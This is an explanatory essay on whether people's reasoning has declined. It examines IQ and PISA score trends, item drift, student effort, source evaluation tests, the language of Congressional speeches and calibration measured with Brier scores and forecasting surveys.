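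Cremieux gives an American example of how much a change in who is tested can affect scores. Ang, Rodgers and Wänström found that children's mathematics scores rose steeply in a survey that followed the children of one generation of women. But the children born later had older mothers, who were better educated and scored higher on tests themselves. Cremieux found a rise of 0.83 SD in the same data, but comparing children of the same mother reduced it to 0.06 SD, which was not statistically significant.

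Fuchs used Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, a set of 60 grids in which people choose the missing piece. The average score rose from 47.5 in 2001 to 52.7 in 2024, a gain of about 0.6 standard deviations. The average dipped slightly in 2011 and then rose quickly, but the 2011 group had less education than the others and the 2018 group was older. Fuchs therefore considers only the comparison between 2001 and 2024 reliable.

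The Raven study has its own problems. Fuchs had to leave half of the 60 puzzles out of the check for drift because at least 90% of people solved each of them. A test publisher had collected the earlier samples to set norms for the test, whereas Fuchs recruited volunteers for 2024 through flyers at stations and tram stops, Facebook groups and Reddit threads. The volunteers had the same mix of ages, sexes and education as the 2001 group, but people who spend 45 minutes on puzzles unpaid probably like puzzles more than most. The SD of scores also shrank from 10.1 to 6.0, which could be because people who do badly at puzzles stayed away, because more people were getting close to full marks, or because weaker people had really improved.

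Fuchs suggests that the studies disagree because they test different abilities. People now navigate with phones and do fewer jigsaws, so they may have become worse at handling shapes but better at finding rules. This is possible, but in both tests people work out a rule from a set of shapes and apply it. It would be surprising if skill at one had fallen by a third of an SD while skill at the other rose by more than half an SD.

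Birth year is a better explanation. The typical German student was born around 1996 in the first sample and 2006 in the last, while the typical person in the Raven study was born around 1957 in the 2001 sample and 1981 in the 2024 sample. People born in the early 1980s could easily be better at these puzzles than those born in the late 1950s, even if people born in 2006 are worse than those born in 1996. In Norway, scores peaked among men born around 1975, so a rise followed by a fall would not be strange. The Raven result is therefore weak evidence about today's teenagers. Effort may also matter, because the Raven volunteers chose to come and got their results afterwards, while the German students had the puzzles added to a long test that didn't count.

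### Abilities that come apart

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and many explain it by a general factor of intelligence, *g*. If the connection between abilities is getting weaker, we can infer less about the other abilities from a fall in scores on one test.

Fuchs explains the idea with a decathlete who starts to train mainly for the long jump. At first her total score rises because she gains more in the long jump than she loses in the other nine events. With further training her gains shrink, and eventually her losses outweigh them. Her total falls, but it would be misleading to say only that she has become a worse athlete, because she has also specialised. A population might specialise in the same way if schools and jobs demanded much of some abilities and little of others.

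There is some evidence that this is happening. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) compared samples of German speakers from 2005 and 2024, 1,267 people in all. A single general factor explained 3.7 to 6.6 percentage points less of the variation in scores in 2024, depending on the analysis. Average scores rose on all six parts of the test, by 0.18 to 1.24 standard deviations.

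The paper suggests that weaker connections between abilities help explain the declines other researchers have found. But every score in these samples went up, so there was no decline to explain. The connections may also have weakened because low scorers gained the most. That narrowed the range of ability, and correlations tend to shrink when people differ less. Height, for example, predicts basketball skill less well among professionals than in the general population. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025) also found gains in reasoning in Austrian military aviation, but no meaningful change in how closely the abilities were connected. It had only 204 participants, so it could easily have missed a small change.

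Even so, the argument depends only on the simpler, well-established point that different abilities can change in different directions. Some kinds of reasoning could therefore improve even as average IQ falls.

### Whether people can still concentrate

Burn-Murdoch explains the decline mostly in terms of attention, so it matters whether people have become worse at concentrating. Psychologists have used the same concentration test, d2, for decades. It consists of lines of the letters d and p with small dashes above and below them. People have 20 seconds per line to cross out every d with exactly two dashes.

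*Is there a Flynn effect for attention?* (Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig, 2023) combined results from 287 samples, with 21,291 people in 32 countries tested between 1990 and 2021. Adults' concentration scores rose slightly and children's did not change. The rise in adults disappeared in an analysis that gave less weight to unusual samples. Scientific American's *People Pay Attention Better Today Than 30 Years Ago* adds that adults in German-speaking countries showed no gain. The results give no sign of a general collapse in concentration, but they do not firmly support the magazine's headline.

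Other tests give mixed results. *Executive function Flynn effects are independent of psychometric g in aging populations* mentions American data in which attention and working memory got worse, alongside the Austrian work in which adults' attention improved.

The d2 test also lasts only eight to ten minutes and demands a new response every second or so, which makes it more like a phone game than a long article. Someone could do very well on it and still give up on a difficult text after two pages. Across all the countries combined, children worked faster over the years but made more mistakes, according to Scientific American, which does fit the worries about young people. In German-speaking countries, however, they made fewer mistakes.

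### Whether students stopped trying

PISA scores might also have fallen because students now try less hard on a test that doesn't count. The OECD reports that in most countries, students said they put less effort into the test in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. The reading test starts by asking students to judge simple written statements as quickly as they can, and the share who rushed and got them wrong rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025.

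If students were tiring sooner than they used to, scores would have fallen most at the end of the session. The OECD could check this because it assigns the order of subjects at random, so the students who do reading in the second hour are comparable to those who do it in the first. Students do score more than 10 points lower in reading if they take it second, but this gap has not grown over the years. In most countries, reading scores fell faster between 2018 and 2025 among students who took reading first than among those who took it second.

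The OECD made a similar check within the science test. A quarter of students answered fixed sets of questions, and the OECD varied whether each set came early, midway or late in the test. In most countries, students did slightly worse on the same questions when they came later. If tiredness explained the decline in scores over time, scores should have fallen furthest in countries where students tired the most. Instead, they fell by similar amounts regardless of how much students tired.

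A third check used the student questionnaire, which asks whether students agree with six statements about belonging at school. Three are positive, such as "I make friends easily at school", and three are negative, such as "I feel lonely at school". A student who ticks "strongly agree" for all six is probably not reading them. In the 23 OECD countries with comparable data, slightly fewer students gave the same answer to all six in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022.

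These checks are evidence against growing tiredness and complete indifference. They are less good at detecting students who try a bit less throughout the test, because a steady drop in effort would lower scores equally in both hours. The evidence on tiredness is also mixed, since reading scores fell more in the later sections of the reading test than in the earlier ones. The OECD reasonably concludes that a measurement problem is unlikely to explain the decline, but reduced effort could still account for part of it.

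A rough calculation suggests that rushing alone accounts for only a small part of the fall in reading scores. The share of students who rushed the opening statements rose by 4 or 5 percentage points. Even if rushing lowered each of those extra students' scores by 100 points, the average would fall by at most 5 points, and reading scores fell by 14 points between 2022 and 2025 alone. Science scores, however, held steady over those three years. If students had stopped caring about PISA, they should have done worse in science too, unless long reading passages put them off more than anything else.

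It also matters why students try less. If they have worked out that PISA doesn't count, we can learn little from lower scores about how they think when a task does count. But if they also skim contracts, medical leaflets and news stories, their disposition to reason has weakened. The OECD finds some support for this more worrying possibility. Reading scores tended to fall further in countries where fewer students described themselves as curious about many different things (a correlation of 0.54), and where fewer said they finish boring tasks (0.33).

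### Which declines survive

Of the reported declines, the fall in teenagers' reading scores is the hardest to dismiss as a change in scores alone. Tiredness does not explain it, and American school leavers and younger children have also done worse on separate reading tests. Someone could still describe it as item drift, since questions with long texts have become harder relative to the others. But whether that counts as drift or decline depends on what the test is meant to measure. A question about the word "Kremlin" can become harder without any important change, because knowing the word has little to do with how well people reason. But a reading test should measure, among other things, whether students can follow an argument over several pages, so if they now find this harder, that is a real decline.

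The Norwegian decline is still evidence that young men became less skilled at arithmetic, but not that they reason worse in general. The French scores are not good evidence of any decline. The American decline that Dworak and colleagues found remains doubtful because the volunteers changed, and no check for drift can correct for that. The decline among German students could still be real. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning students to do the same puzzles on paper or on a screen. If the students using paper scored about 0.25 SD higher, the difference in format would account for most of the decline.

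The claim that reasoning has declined across the board is the hardest to defend. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect* combines more than 3,000 changes in test scores from over two million people between 1909 and 2025. Trends in narrow abilities range from a loss of about 1 IQ point a decade to a gain of about 3. Most of that period came before the recent declines, so the averages could hide a later downturn. The paper also warns that drift limits what can be concluded from any of the trends. Unless researchers have shown that a test stayed equally hard, its scores cannot establish whether people's reasoning has improved, declined or held steady.

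## Whether people judge sources and evidence less well than before

An intelligence test that stayed equally hard for a century would still miss much of what makes people reason well. The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak argue that rationality needs its own test. They define rationality as holding beliefs that fit the evidence and acting in ways that serve one's goals. People taking an IQ test know there is a problem to solve, but someone reading the news has to notice the problem first. In 2016 the three psychologists published the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, which has 20 subtests on topics such as probability, scientific reasoning and belief in conspiracy theories.

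The weak correlations between intelligence and single reasoning tasks, which are part of their case, make intelligence and reasoning look more separate than they are, because a short task is a noisy measure. Suppose that 20 tasks each correlate with intelligence at 0.3 and with one another at 0.2. Much of the noise would cancel out in the total score, which would correlate with intelligence at 20 × 0.3 / √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.2), or about 0.61. Intelligence would then account for about 37% of the variation in the total, so many clever people could still reason badly.

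If that is roughly right, IQ scores could rise for decades without people getting better at judging claims, or fall without people getting worse at it. The 2016 test is too new to show a trend across generations. Source evaluation means judging how far to trust a claim based on who makes it, what evidence they have and what stake they have in it. It is narrower than rationality but easier to observe.

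### A video from Russia

*Students' Civic Online Reasoning* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested 3,446 American high school students on six tasks, with a live internet connection throughout. In one task, students saw an anonymous Facebook post with a video of ballot stuffing and were asked whether the post provided "strong evidence of voter fraud" in the 2016 Democratic primaries (Breakstone, *Civic Preparation in a Digital Age*, 2025).

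The video was filmed in Russia, but students could watch it ten times without learning that. A better approach is to open a new tab and find out what other people have said about the video. Researchers call this *lateral reading*, because the reader moves sideways across browser tabs instead of down the page, and professional fact-checkers do it routinely.

Over half the students believed that the video was strong evidence of fraud. They were free to search the web, but The Fulcrum reports that only three of the 3,446 found the source. When they assessed a website that promised factual reports on climate science, 96% never learned that the organisation behind it had ties to the fossil fuel industry. Students often relied on a site's appearance, a respectable ending to its address, its About page and the amount of information it offered, nearly all of which the site's owner controls.

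According to the News Literacy Project, scorers rated an answer "Beginning" if it was wrong or used an irrelevant strategy, "Emerging" if it was partly right, and "Mastery" if the student evaluated the source well and explained their reasoning.

These results are poor, but the reason for them is less clear. Some students may not have known that they should search, and others may not have bothered for a test that had nothing to do with their lives. Adults also skip checking when more depends on it. Breakstone quotes a businessman whose mistaken tweet spread far more widely than he expected, and who said he was too busy to fact-check everything he posted. Whether people don't know how to check or don't bother may not matter much for predicting what they will believe online, but it matters a lot for deciding whether to teach them how.

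The study also can't show whether teenagers have got worse. At the same age, their grandparents mostly got news from papers and broadcasters whose editors had checked some of it, and nobody tested how well they would have judged an anonymous video. Some evidence suggests that individuals improve with age or education. *An exploratory analysis of how civic online reasoning develops during college*, a 2026 conference paper, followed students at a large public university for three years. At the start, 70% were at the lowest level, and their skills improved over time. But even if every student improved after arriving, each new class could arrive worse prepared than the last.

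### Telling true from false, or disbelieving everything

Headline tests are cheaper to run. People read a mix of true and false headlines and say which they believe. The results are easy to misread because someone can reject more false headlines simply by rejecting more headlines of every kind.

Suppose a woman takes a test with 10 true and 10 false headlines, then takes an equally hard one ten years later:

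| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 14 of 20 |
| Second test | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 14 of 20 |

A hypothetical reader takes two tests, each with 10 true and 10 false headlines. From the first test to the second, her score on the false headlines rises from 6 to 9, while her score on the true ones falls from 8 to 5. Researchers who used only false headlines might conclude that she had learned to spot fake news. With both kinds, they would see that she believed true headlines 40 percentage points more often than false ones in each test, so she had become more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart.

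Some researchers instead use d′ ("d-prime"), which converts each percentage to a position on a normal curve before subtracting. On this measure she improves a little, from 1.09 to 1.28, because the drop from 40% to 10% is larger on the curve than the drop from 80% to 50%. A small trend in such scores can therefore depend on which formula the researchers chose.

Her suspicion would also reduce her accuracy more in everyday life than on the test. If 95 of every 100 headlines she sees are true, she would have judged 79 of the 100 correctly at the time of the first test but only 52 at the time of the second. If people stopped believing anything, they would do very well on a quiz about hoaxes but know less about the world.

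The ballot video has a similar weakness, since a student who distrusts everything on Facebook would also reject it. The Stanford scorers partly avoided the problem by reading students' reasons as well as their conclusions.

### Why these tests age quickly

Researchers could give the Stanford tasks to new students every few years, but the results would soon be hard to compare because the tasks would get easier even if students got no better at judging sources. A search for the ballot video is now likely to bring up articles about the study itself. The search engine may also put an AI-written summary above the results, and the test would then measure how well students do with AI help.

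Other tasks would become harder, such as judging a website by its appearance. A polished site with a detailed About page used to take some money or effort to make, so it was weak evidence that someone serious was behind it. Anyone can now produce one with AI in minutes. Someone who judges sites exactly as she did in 2015 will be wrong more often because the signs she relies on are no longer evidence of a serious source, though it is debatable whether she has become a worse reasoner.

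This is an extreme form of item drift, because a website can change or disappear from one school year to the next, while the meaning of a vocabulary question may change over decades. New tasks would keep the test relevant, but a fall in scores might then only mean that the new tasks were harder.

Researchers could partly solve this by replacing the tasks gradually. In each round, they could randomly assign half the students to the previous tasks and the other half to new ones. If students averaged 50% on the old tasks and 40% on the new, the new tasks would be 10 points harder, and researchers could allow for that in the next round. This works only while the old tasks are still valid, so the rounds would have to be close together.

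### What PISA adds

PISA has a much longer record, and its 2025 results led the OECD to warn about how well teenagers judge information. The warning draws on several kinds of evidence, only some of which come from testing students:

| Measure | Kind of evidence | What it can show over time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading tasks that involve evaluating texts | Tested skill | A decline since 2018 |
| Fast, wrong answers | Behaviour during the test | A rise since 2018 |
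| Science tasks that involve evaluating information | Tested skill | Little, because the emphasis is new |
| Views on checking sources and trusting science | Self-report | Nothing, from the 2025 figures alone |

The OECD's summary lists evaluating information and making connections across several sources among the skills that declined steeply. Its fuller analysis shows that success rates on evaluating and reflecting fell especially far between 2018 and 2022, but that by 2025 the decline was similar across types of task. Students had become worse at simpler kinds of reading as well as at judging what they read.

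It is also hard to separate students' ability to judge sources from their ability to read them. Evaluation tasks often require students to remember and combine several pieces of information, and students now struggle most with long texts. A student who gives up halfway through the second of two articles will look as though she can't compare sources. The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* notes that reading was a minor subject in 2025. Minor subjects get less testing time, so the breakdown by type of task is probably less precise than the overall score.

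Published figures on hasty reading differ, apparently because they measure different things. The OECD's summary says that instances of it nearly doubled to 9% between 2018 and 2025, while Education News' *Global reading decline raises warning for Kenya* gives a rise from 6.6% to 11.4%. The 11.4% is the share of students who rushed the reading test's opening statements and got them wrong. The 9% appears to be a share of answers, since Politis' *PISA 2025 Report Highlights Persistent Education Challenges in Cyprus* reports that 8.9% of reading responses across the OECD were both wrong and much faster than expected. In Cyprus the figure was 24.9%.

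Both figures count a fast answer only if it is wrong, so they can rise even when students hurry no more than before. Suppose students answer 20 of every 100 questions very quickly in both years, but get 5 of those wrong in the first year and 9 in the later one. Hasty answers would rise from 5% to 9%. The OECD also found that students left fewer questions unreached at the end of the test, so some of the new hasty answers may be guesses at questions that earlier students never got to.

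The 11.4% doesn't directly measure how well students evaluate sources, because the opening statements don't require them to judge any. Hasty reading is still a bad sign for source evaluation, since someone who answers before taking in a sentence is unlikely to consider who wrote it.

The science test comes closer. To reach Level 2, which the OECD treats as the baseline, students should be able to judge a source by a simple criterion such as expertise or scientific consensus. At Levels 3 and 4, they should be able to compare sources and say whether evidence supports a claim. About 74% of students in OECD countries reached at least Level 2 in 2025, but that level also requires other scientific skills, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many can judge a source. The University of Hong Kong's *Scientific Literacy* explains that the 2025 test put new emphasis on finding and evaluating scientific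 information because so much of it is now online. This makes the test more relevant, but it also means there are no long-term data on this skill. Still, science scores have been steady since 2022, which is some evidence against a sudden collapse in teenagers' ability to handle evidence.

The most quoted figure is the weakest, because it reflects what students think people should do, not whether they check sources themselves. According to the OECD's summary, only 46% of students "reported both checking the credibility of information sources" and trusting scientific evidence over common sense, so over half may be vulnerable to misinformation. But the OECD's chapter on attitudes shows that the 46% had only agreed that people *should* check information from one source against other reliable sources before accepting it, and disagreed that we should "rely more on common sense and less on scientific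 studies".

Another 37% agreed with both statements, which is not obviously a mistake. Someone who reads that mushrooms halve the risk of mental decline might reasonably let common sense count against a single study. Students in this group scored much lower in science than the 46%, averaging 466 against 532. But they also scored 66 points lower in reading, so some may have found the statements confusing.

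The OECD's two accounts differ on the remaining students. In the summary, 11% trust science without checking sources and 5% neither trust science nor check sources. In the chapter, 11% do neither. The summary's version fits better with the chapter's figure that 43% of all students favoured common sense, since 37% and 5% make 42%, whereas 37% and 11% make 48%. The 46% figure is the same in both.

About 84% of students, the first two groups combined, agreed that people should check sources. In the Stanford study, 4% did the simple search that would have revealed who was behind the climate website. The comparison is loose because the students came from different countries and took part years apart, but such a large gap suggests that agreeing with the principle has little to do with acting on it. If the OECD asked the same two questions again in 2035, a change in the answers would show a change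 in what teenagers thought they ought to say.

### Reading a trend from public texts

Old speeches and books offer a way round the lack of old tests. The simplest approach is to measure how complicated the language is. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, for example, estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

By measures like this, the president's State of the Union address has become much simpler since the nineteenth century. Sentences in books and other writing have also become shorter.

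The formula doesn't measure the quality of an argument. A speech with 30 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores at grade 15, about the level of a third-year university student. If an editor splits every sentence in two and changes nothing else, the score drops to grade 9. The argument is the same, and listeners will probably find it easier to spot a flaw in it.

The State of the Union also changed from a written report, which presidents sent to Congress for most of the nineteenth century, to a speech. Woodrow Wilson went back to delivering it in person in 1913, and since 1947 the audience has included people watching on television. Reading a nineteenth-century report aloud to them would be poor judgement. As more people learn to read, writers who want a wide audience also have reason to write more simply, so the average reading level of texts could fall because literacy had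 improved.

Aroyehun and colleagues (2025) tried to measure something closer to reasoning in 8 million speeches given in the US Congress between 1879 and 2022. *The role of epistemic drift in online civic discourse about science*, a review by two of the researchers, Lewandowsky and Garcia, describes the method. The team made one list of words associated with evidence, such as "determine" and "examine", and another of words associated with intuition, such as "feel" and "guess". They then used a model that represents each word as a string of numbers based on which other words tend to appear near it, so the numbers for "ice" are closer to those for "water" than to those for "fashion". They averaged the numbers for the words in each list and each speech to calculate how similar the speech was to each list. A speech's score is its similarity to the evidence list minus its similarity to the intuition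 list, so a speech with similarities of 0.40 and 0.35 would score 0.05. The method can score a speech even if it contains none of the listed words.

Scores peaked in 1975–76 and have fallen since. By 2020–2022 the speeches were closer to the language of intuition. The fall appears in both parties and in nearly all of the 20 policy areas the team examined, and it has been especially steep among Republicans in recent years. International affairs differs in that its scores have fallen almost continuously since the 1880s.

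The measure does correlate with how politicians treat sources. In nearly 4 million tweets, members of Congress who used more language of sincerity and intuition were also more likely to link to news sites that professional raters judged unreliable. The association was small for Democrats and stronger for Republicans.

But a speech can sound evidence-based without being well reasoned. A senator who said the evidence proves vaccines cause autism would be using evidence-based language to make a false claim. One speech that Lewandowsky and Garcia give as an example of such language is mostly a complaint that another senator hasn't read a committee's report. In one of their intuition-based examples, a senator argues wittily that clever people can be on the wrong side of history.

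The audience in Congress also changed when television cameras came into the House of Representatives in 1979 and the Senate in 1986. A member who once had to persuade colleagues could now speak to voters at home. Scores peaked a few years before the cameras arrived, so the cameras can't explain why the decline began, but they might help explain why it continued.

Lewandowsky and Garcia describe an experiment in which participants replied to invented tweets on controversial topics. Participants talked more about sincerity when the tweet stressed sincerity, and used more facts when it stressed accuracy. If a single tweet can change how people write, a fall in evidence-based language over fifty years could reflect a change in how politicians talk to one another and to voters, without any change in how well they can reason. It would still be a loss if laws came to depend less on evidence as a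 result.

These texts are weak evidence about the average person, since members of Congress are an unusual group and often have staff write their speeches. School examination essays from past decades would be better evidence, if enough of them survive. Examiners could mark the essays in random order, without knowing their dates, for how well each student used evidence. They would still have to choose questions that students in every decade had been taught to answer.

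## Whether confidence matches accuracy, and whether that can be followed over years

Tests of source evaluation go out of date quickly, and calibration seems to avoid this problem. Researchers ask people questions and how sure they are of each answer, then check whether, for example, the answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In principle the subject doesn't matter, so calibration could be compared between people who know different things, including people of different generations. Someone who knows nothing about a subject can still be perfectly calibrated if they give 50% confidence to every yes-or-no answer and get half of them right.

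Calibration also matters in practice. A reader who wrongly believes a health story will probably look it up before changing her diet if she is only 55% sure of it, but not if she is 99% sure.

### Scoring a confident answer

The usual score comes from weather forecasting. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed taking the gap between each stated probability and what happened, squaring it, and averaging the results:

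Brier score = average of (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In a quiz, the event is "my answer is right". A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Being completely sure and wrong costs 1, the worst possible result. (Some researchers add the squared gaps for "right" and "wrong" together, which doubles the score, so published figures are comparable only if they use the same version.)

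People can't improve their expected score by overstating or understating their confidence. If the true chance of being right is p and the stated chance is f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p.

Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

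Calculating reliability and resolution starts with grouping together all the answers given with the same confidence. *Reliability* is the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that are right, squared and averaged over all the answers. It is what people usually mean by calibration and, despite the name, lower is better. *Resolution* is the gap between each group's share of right answers and the overall share, squared and averaged in the same way. It is high if people are right much more often when they feel sure than when they don't. *Uncertainty* is the overall share of right answers multiplied by the overall share of wrong ones.

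Suppose people give 100 yes-or-no answers, all at 80% confidence, and 60 are right. Each right answer scores 0.2², or 0.04, and each wrong one scores 0.8², or 0.64, so the average score is 0.28. Reliability is (0.8 − 0.6)², or 0.04. Resolution is 0 because all the answers are in the same confidence group. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24.

Now give the same people easier questions, and suppose they are still 80% confident every time:

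| Right answers out of 100 | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 95 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.07 |

With 80 right answers their calibration looks perfect, and with 95 they look too modest, though the people and their stated confidence are the same. If a researcher had used the quiz with 60 right answers in 2005 and the one with 80 in 2025, she might have wrongly reported that the public had learned to judge its own knowledge.

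Confidence can also be well calibrated without being useful. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) describes a city where it rains on half the days, on average, and a forecaster who always puts the chance of rain at 50%. He is perfectly calibrated, but no one can use his forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella. In the quiz, someone could instead be certain of 50 answers and get them all right, and be 60% sure of the other 50 and get 30 right. She has 80 right answers, like the group in the middle row, and is also perfectly calibrated, but she knows which of her answers to trust, so her resolution is 0.04 and her Brier score is 0.12.

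### Why hard questions make people look overconfident

People feel surer about easier questions, but their confidence usually rises less than their accuracy does. They tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect.

People are more overconfident on hard questions partly because, as Moore and colleagues put it, there is more room to be overconfident on difficult items. On a yes-or-no question, no one should be less than 50% sure of the answer they chose. If the questions are so hard that people are only guessing, they will be right about half the time, so any error in their confidence must be overconfidence. If the questions are so easy that everyone gets them right, any error must be underconfidence.

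How hard a task feels probably matters as well as how hard it is. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, gave 138 Americans several ten-question tests and asked them to estimate their scores. In one test, participants guessed people's weights from photographs, and a guess within 10 pounds counted as right. On average, they thought they had got about 5.2 right but had got only 1.6. In another, they saw blurred images for a quarter of a second each and chose which of two things each one showed, so random guessing would get 5 right on average. They thought they had got 2.4 right but had got 5.6.

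The same people were very overconfident when guessing weights but very underconfident when identifying blurred pictures. Both tasks were hard, but guessing a weight feels like something anyone can do, while identifying a blurred picture feels hopeless. Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, had devised the blurred-picture test because scores on most tests of overconfidence depend on how good people are at the task. The test may be useful for comparing people, but we can't use it to judge whether people in general are overconfident.

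### What a valid series would need

To follow calibration over the years, researchers would have to keep the questions equally difficult. Reusing old questions doesn't guarantee this, because their difficulty can change over time (item drift). For example, a question about a foreign leader gets easier when he is in the news. Choosing new questions that people answer correctly just as often doesn't guarantee it either, because people might have learned more in the meantime. The best approach is probably to ask questions with a wide range of difficulty in every round, then compare people's confidence on questions that the same share of them got right.

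A survey that tracks confidence over years would also have to ask about it in the same way each time. One common method is to ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a quantity, such as the length of the Nile. Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that such ranges contain the truth as little as 50% of the time, a gap of 40 percentage points. Yet a review that Moore and colleagues cite puts average overconfidence across earlier studies at only 9 points. A survey that switched from ranges to yes-or-no questions could therefore appear to show a large improvement in a single year. Participants would also have to answer without an AI assistant, or their confidence would partly be confidence in the assistant.

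Measuring an individual's calibration requires many questions. Suppose someone is exactly 80% likely to be right each time and says so. On a ten-question quiz, the share she gets right will typically miss 80% by about 13 percentage points through luck alone. Her reliability score will average 0.8 × 0.2 / 10, or 0.016, when it should be 0. With 100 questions it would average 0.0016. If the quiz got shorter over the years, calibration would appear to get worse even if it hadn't changed.

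When only the average matters, testing many people makes up for giving each person a short quiz, but not for using few different questions overall. If 10,000 people all answer the same ten questions and two of those questions happen to be misleading, the group will look overconfident.

The questions should cover several subjects too. In an earlier round with 381 people, Li and colleagues compared how much people overestimated their scores when guessing weights, solving pattern puzzles and predicting baseball results. The average correlation between tasks was only 0.12. Another measure, based on how widely people expected everyone's scores to be spread, correlated at 0.68. But the true spread on each task was the same for every participant, so that correlation shows only that some people habitually predict narrower spreads than others, not that they are consistently worse calibrated. Because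 overestimation on one task barely predicts overestimation on another, a trend in overconfidence about weights or baseball would be a poor guide to how people judge the news.

Finally, the people would have to be representative of the population. This is the condition that the existing series are furthest from meeting.

### Economists since 1968

The longest series comes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs. Every quarter, economists divide 100% probability among ranges for next year's growth or inflation. An economist might put 20% on growth of 1 to 2% and 60% on growth of 2 to 3%.

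Campbell and Moore analysed 16,559 of these forecasts, going back to 1968. On average the economists were 53% confident but were right only 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). When they were 100% sure, they were right two-thirds of the time. The 23% is better than chance, since a random guess among the ten ranges would be right about 10% of the time. But a 30-point gap between confidence and accuracy is very large for people who forecast for a living and soon find out whether they were right.

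A different analysis of the same survey is more favorable to the economists. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, compares their squared errors between 1982 and 2022 with the variance implied by their own probabilities. If they were well calibrated, the ratio of the two would be 1. For forecasts one to two years ahead it was between 2 and 4, so errors were typically 1.4 to 2 times as large as the economists expected. For forecasts less than three quarters ahead it was below 1, so they were slightly more accurate than they expected. The estimates are imprecise, and those for inflation are compatible with good calibration at every horizon.

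These results are hard to reconcile with an average gap of 30 points. Campbell and Moore looked at whether one favoured range was right, while the New York Fed's analysis used the whole spread of probabilities and had to estimate its shape. The post reports that the method used to estimate the shape makes a big difference, especially for longer horizons. If experts can look badly overconfident or slightly underconfident depending on the method, a small change over time would be very hard to interpret.

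The survey also shows that measured calibration can worsen when the world becomes harder to predict. Forecasting errors for both growth and inflation rose dramatically after the pandemic began. The economists' average uncertainty about growth doubled in 2020, but their uncertainty about inflation barely rose between 2020 and 2022, so their calibration on inflation must have looked much worse in those years. They arguably should have noticed that the world had become less predictable, and not doing so was a real failure of judgement. But they hadn't become worse reasoners since 2019, when the same habits had worked well enough.

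The 16,559 forecasts also provide much less information about trends than a sample of that size normally would. Dozens of economists forecast the same inflation figure, and a single surprise makes nearly all of them wrong at once. Half a century of annual growth figures provides only about fifty outcomes. The survey's organisers have also changed the ranges several times, and outcomes are more likely to fall within wider ranges.

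Researchers at Duke and Ohio State collected a similar series from finance executives. They followed thousands of forecasts for the American stock market, each with a range that the executive was 80% sure would contain the result. Institutional Investor's *CFOs Think They Know More Than They Do* reports that the executives were more overconfident than in the researchers' original study, though they learned somewhat from experience. As with inflation, a few turbulent years in the market would make the executives look worse.

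### Three years of forecasting tournaments

Calibration can be much better than this. Between 2011 and 2014, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a tournament in which volunteers forecast world events, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. Moore and colleagues studied 494,552 forecasts from 2,860 people on 344 questions. On average, the volunteers were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. Their calibration was worst when they were certain, as those forecasts came true 84% of the time.

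In the first month, the volunteers were 59.0% confident and 57.0% accurate. In the last month of the third year, they were 76.4% confident and 76.1% accurate. The tournament recorded every probability and scored every outcome, but the questions changed over time, so these averages misleadingly make it look as though the volunteers became far better forecasters and almost eliminated their overconfidence. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference in calibration between people with one, two and three years' experience, as the quiz example would lead us to expect.

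An experiment within the tournament provided better evidence of a change in calibration. Moore and colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to an hour of online training in thinking about probabilities, which included a warning about overconfidence. Among those who worked alone, overconfidence was 4.3 points without training and 2.0 points with it, and the benefit lasted for the whole forecasting year. If an hour's training can halve overconfidence, a change in a population's calibration might only mean that more people had become used to giving percentages, which could happen through weather apps or betting without anyone getting better at weighing evidence.

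Separate studies can't reliably be combined to show a longer trend, because their conditions differ. In Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, published in 2005, average overconfidence was 12 points, against about 2 points in the tournament. But Tetlock's experts got little feedback and no reward for accuracy, while the tournament's volunteers saw their scores on a leaderboard. The two groups also forecast different events over different periods. Within Tetlock's own data, overconfidence ranged from about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside the experts' fields to over 20 points for long-term forecasts within them.

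### No series for the general public

None of these series covers the general public. In the tournament, 83% of the volunteers were men, 26% had a doctorate, and fewer than 1% had not graduated from college. Economists and finance directors are even less typical. Ordinary people are probably more overconfident than the volunteers, who chose to spend hours a week on forecasting, but that is a guess, and it doesn't show whether their overconfidence has changed over time.

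The New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations comes closest for adults, because it collects probabilities from ordinary consumers. Researchers could compare their inflation forecasts with the actual figures. But everyone would be forecasting the same few numbers, so researchers could check a decade of forecasts against only about ten years of outcomes, including one very large surprise.

An alternative for teenagers comes from the 2012 PISA survey, in which students rated their familiarity with 16 mathematical concepts on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well, understand the concept". Three of the concepts do not exist: "proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction". Claiming knowledge one doesn't or couldn't have is called *overclaiming*.

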